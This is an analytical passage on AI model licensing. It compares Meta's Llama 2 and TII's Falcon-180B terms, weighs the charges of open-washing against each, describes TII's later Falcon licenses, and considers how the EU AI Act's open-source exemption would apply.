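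EleutherAI, a research group that had published its own language model along with the training code and data, also welcomed the release but objected to Meta calling it open source. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023) reproduces the group's post of 21 July, which praised the license as Meta's most permissive yet but said the group was "extremely sad" that Meta was continuing to "spread misinformation" about it.

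The technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols was harsher. In an opinion piece for The Register, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*, he wrote that Meta was "simply open source washing an open but ultimately proprietary LLM". He also quoted Amanda Brock, the chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, who accepted that the OSI had not approved the license but called Llama 2 "a significant release of Open Technology" that would help bring AI to more people. Her view is compatible with the OSI's, since a release can be valuable even if it is mislabeled.

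In November 2023, Maffulli of the OSI reported that many people in AI still considered Llama 2 open source, "or open enough", although his rebuttal of that claim had been widely read. The OSI had two full-time employees at the time and expected less than $800,000 in revenue that year. The dispute over Llama 2 may have encouraged TII to choose the term "open access" in September, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

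### Tarkowski's argument about Falcon

Alek Tarkowski asked "Is Falcon an example of AI openwashing?" in a subheading of his October 2023 article for Open Future. He called Llama 2 "a prime case" and wrote that Falcon followed "a similar pattern". That is close to a yes, but he did not answer the question directly.

He starts by contrasting TII's talk of open-sourcing its models with a license that doesn't meet the open source standard. He was right about the license, but his evidence for the talk was weaker. He cited TII's statement that all its models were "open source or open access" and its description of Falcon-180B as an open access model. TII did not call Falcon-180B open source in either, and the first statement was accurate, since Falcon-40B was under Apache 2.0. The press release's promise to contribute to the open source community would have been stronger evidence.

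Tarkowski also found the "open access" label itself confusing because the term comes from academic publishing. Falcon-180B is open in roughly the academic sense, since anyone who accepts the license can download it. But a company cannot tell from the label whether it may sell access to the model.

Tarkowski then distinguished the license's behavioral restrictions, which he was willing to defend, from its anti-competitive ones. The hosting clause interested him most because of what it revealed about computing power. He cited *Open (For Business)*, which argues that a few companies control the computing resources AI developers need, so sharing code mostly brings those companies new customers. He extended this argument from training models to running them. A public body that wants to offer an AI service usually has to rent machines from a large cloud company, even if the model is free. On this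 view, TII was using the hosting clause to try to control the most valuable part of the business.

This is a good explanation of why a developer might give away the weights but keep control over hosting. Tarkowski was less convincing when he wrote that the clause most probably did not affect researchers and amateurs who host models themselves. Few of them had enough memory to run Falcon-180B alone, and Petals, which let them pool their machines, held back a feature because of the clause.

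Finally, Tarkowski said that Amazon did not seem bound by the hosting restrictions. TII had trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's cloud, which also offered the model to customers, and he suggested that the restrictions could be seen as protecting this relationship and strengthening Amazon's position. This was an inference, and he acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership.

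Other explanations are at least as plausible. Amazon may have obtained a hosting license like any other applicant, or it may have rented customers machines to run their own dedicated copies, which TII allows without a hosting license. TII may also have wanted to earn money from hosting or keep that market for a company of its own. In May 2025, Amazon announced a collaboration with TII and its sister company AI71, but that does not show why TII wrote the clause in 2023.

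### Meta and TII compared

Tarkowski described the Falcon-180B and Llama 2 licenses as similar, and both combine a use policy with commercial limits. But they affect different people, and TII and Meta described them differently.

| | Llama 2 | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs special permission | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Anyone offering third parties shared or managed API access |
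| Training other language models | Forbidden | Not expressly forbidden |
| Use policy | A long list, including whole areas of work | Four general prohibitions |
| Developer's label | "Open source" | "Open access" |

A start-up selling API access to a medical version of Llama 2 would not need Meta's permission, but it would need TII's to do the same with Falcon-180B. Google could add Falcon-180B to its email service without asking TII, but it is large enough to need Meta's permission to use Llama 2.

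Meta's user limit affects a handful of giant companies, while TII's clause affects a whole line of business, including its smallest firms. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst whom Vaughan-Nichols quoted, compared Meta's terms to Linux being "open source unless you worked at Facebook". The Falcon equivalent would be a Linux that anyone could use except to run a web-hosting company, which would arguably have done Linux more damage. But TII's license is more generous to developers who want to train another model on a model's output, and its use policy is shorter, though no less vague.

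TII's public claims were more accurate than Meta's. Meta told the public that Llama 2 was open source and was asked to correct the claim. No TII text from the launch calls Falcon-180B open source, and the license's introductory note warns that hosted services "may require a separate license". Tarkowski complained that Falcon's documentation did not explain the limits TII had added. That complaint was too strong on hosting, although the press release did not mention the hosting clause.

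If open-washing requires a false claim to be open source, TII is mostly not guilty of it. The broader meaning, making a product seem more open than it is, fits some of its publicity. TII called the license permissive, contrasted the model with "closed source" rivals and left the hosting clause out of its announcement. It also benefited when journalists called the model open source, whether or not it intended this. This is a milder offense than Meta's, because TII's claims did not contradict its license.

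TII is not known to have replied publicly to Tarkowski or to the general charge of open-washing. The closest thing to a reply is on its website, which plainly describes the hosting restriction but does not discuss whether the institute's other publicity was misleading.

### Do users care about the definition?

Some users think the argument is irrelevant. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted the posts by topic with software, and selected heavily discussed threads on relevant topics. One researcher coded these threads by hand, with regular team discussions. The paper gives the sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

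Some purists on the forum insisted that an open source model must come with its training data and code so that others could rebuild it. Others drew on software licensing and thought that open code for running a model was enough, even without the weights. Many members were pragmatists who cared about what they could do with a release. They argued that an individual or ordinary business would never grow large enough to reach the commercial limits, so the limits rarely mattered to them. One member said that Meta did not owe anybody its models and asked for a little more gratitude.

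Lee and colleagues concluded that critics should use the term "open washing" more precisely. Members knew that many releases lacked training data or had restrictive licenses, and used them anyway. This weakens the idea that the label deceives experienced users. It is less informative about journalists, officials or company managers, who may rely on the label without reading the license. Lee and colleagues still thought it important to guard against misuse of "open source".

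The study is about enthusiasts who had already chosen to run open models, and its account of their views does not discuss Falcon-180B. Their practical test might favor Llama 2. The pragmatists forgave Meta's limit because it was so high, but TII's clause has no minimum size and can affect a hobby project on its first day. The enthusiasts also valued privacy and independence from online services, which are hard to get from a model too large for a home computer. Those who sold fine-tuned models or installed them on a client's own machines would have had less to complain about, since TII allows both.

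### TII's later licenses

TII dropped the hosting clause from the licenses it wrote after Falcon-180B but kept the acceptable use policy. The terms it published for Falcon 2 in May 2024, Falcon Mamba in August and Falcon 3 in December do not require permission for hosting. A start-up can therefore sell shared API access to Falcon 3 without applying to TII. It still has to follow the use policy and pass it on to anyone who receives the model. TII kept the same four prohibitions for Falcon 3, but it can change the policy.

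The December 2024 license is not tied to particular models, so TII can apply it to new releases. It probably did this with Falcon-H1 in May 2025, although the license's name varies between sources. The Technology Innovation Institute's model card, *Falcon-H1-7B-Base*, lists a "Falcon-LLM License", while Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* refers to the "TII Falcon License".

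TII used the label "open source" more readily as it relaxed its license terms. Its website calls Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba and Falcon 3 open source. In January 2026, it announced Falcon H1R 7B as "an open-source model under the Falcon TII License", in a press release that City AM carried as *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning*. Perhaps TII thought that only the hosting clause had kept Falcon-180B from being open source. The OSI would disagree, because it also rejects binding use policies. The charge of open-washing is therefore stronger against these later models than against Falcon-180B, even though their licenses are less restrictive.

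The September 2025 *Falcon* entry in the European Open Source AI Index describes the "Falcon LLM License" as "not an open license". The index's reviewers check whether OSI-approved licenses cover a whole project, including its data and training code. They found Falcon's weights and a thorough model card, but no training code and only a small sample of the base model's training data. The entry assesses Falcon-H1, so the hosting clause is unlikely to have influenced the verdict. Falcon-180B would fail the same test more clearly because it has both that clause and the use policy.

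TII was not unusual in publishing less than a full open source release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open models and found that none came with the training data information that the OSI's AI definition requires.

TII has since released at least one model under an approved license. In *TII Launches Falcon Perception, A New Multimodal AI Model*, the Technology Innovation Institute (2026) promised to publish a small model for analyzing images "as open source". Its model card, *Falcon Perception*, lists the ordinary Apache 2.0 license, so calling this model open source is accurate.

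### The European Union's exemption

In the European Union, an open source license can now exempt a developer from some legal duties. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers outside the EU, such as TII, must also appoint a representative there. Models under a free and open source license are exempt from these duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose a systemic risk. Providers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

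A model with a license clause like Hosting Use would very probably not qualify for this exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the Act, list "requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases" among the terms that disqualify a license. This describes TII's clause almost exactly. The guidelines also list limits based on the number of users, which would rule out Llama 2's license.

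TII could argue that its clause is not purely commercial, since it covers free hosting too. That would not help much, because the Commission also says more generally that a provider may not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it. TII restricts use and reserves the right to charge.

The Commission is more tolerant of use policies than the OSI is. It accepts specific safety terms that address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided they are proportionate and do not discriminate. TII's ban on exploiting children might well pass. Its bans on disparaging people and breaking any applicable law are much broader, so even the later Falcon licenses could lose the exemption. Courts may also interpret the Act differently from the Commission.

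The exemption would help TII if Falcon-180B's license qualified. TII used 43,500 petaflop-days of compute to train the model, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. This is well above the 10²³ at which the Commission generally presumes a model is general-purpose, but below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. According to EUbusiness, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Falcon-180B is still on the EU market then, TII will probably have to supply the documentation and appoint a representative, unless it moves the model to Apache 2.0, as it did with Falcon-40B.
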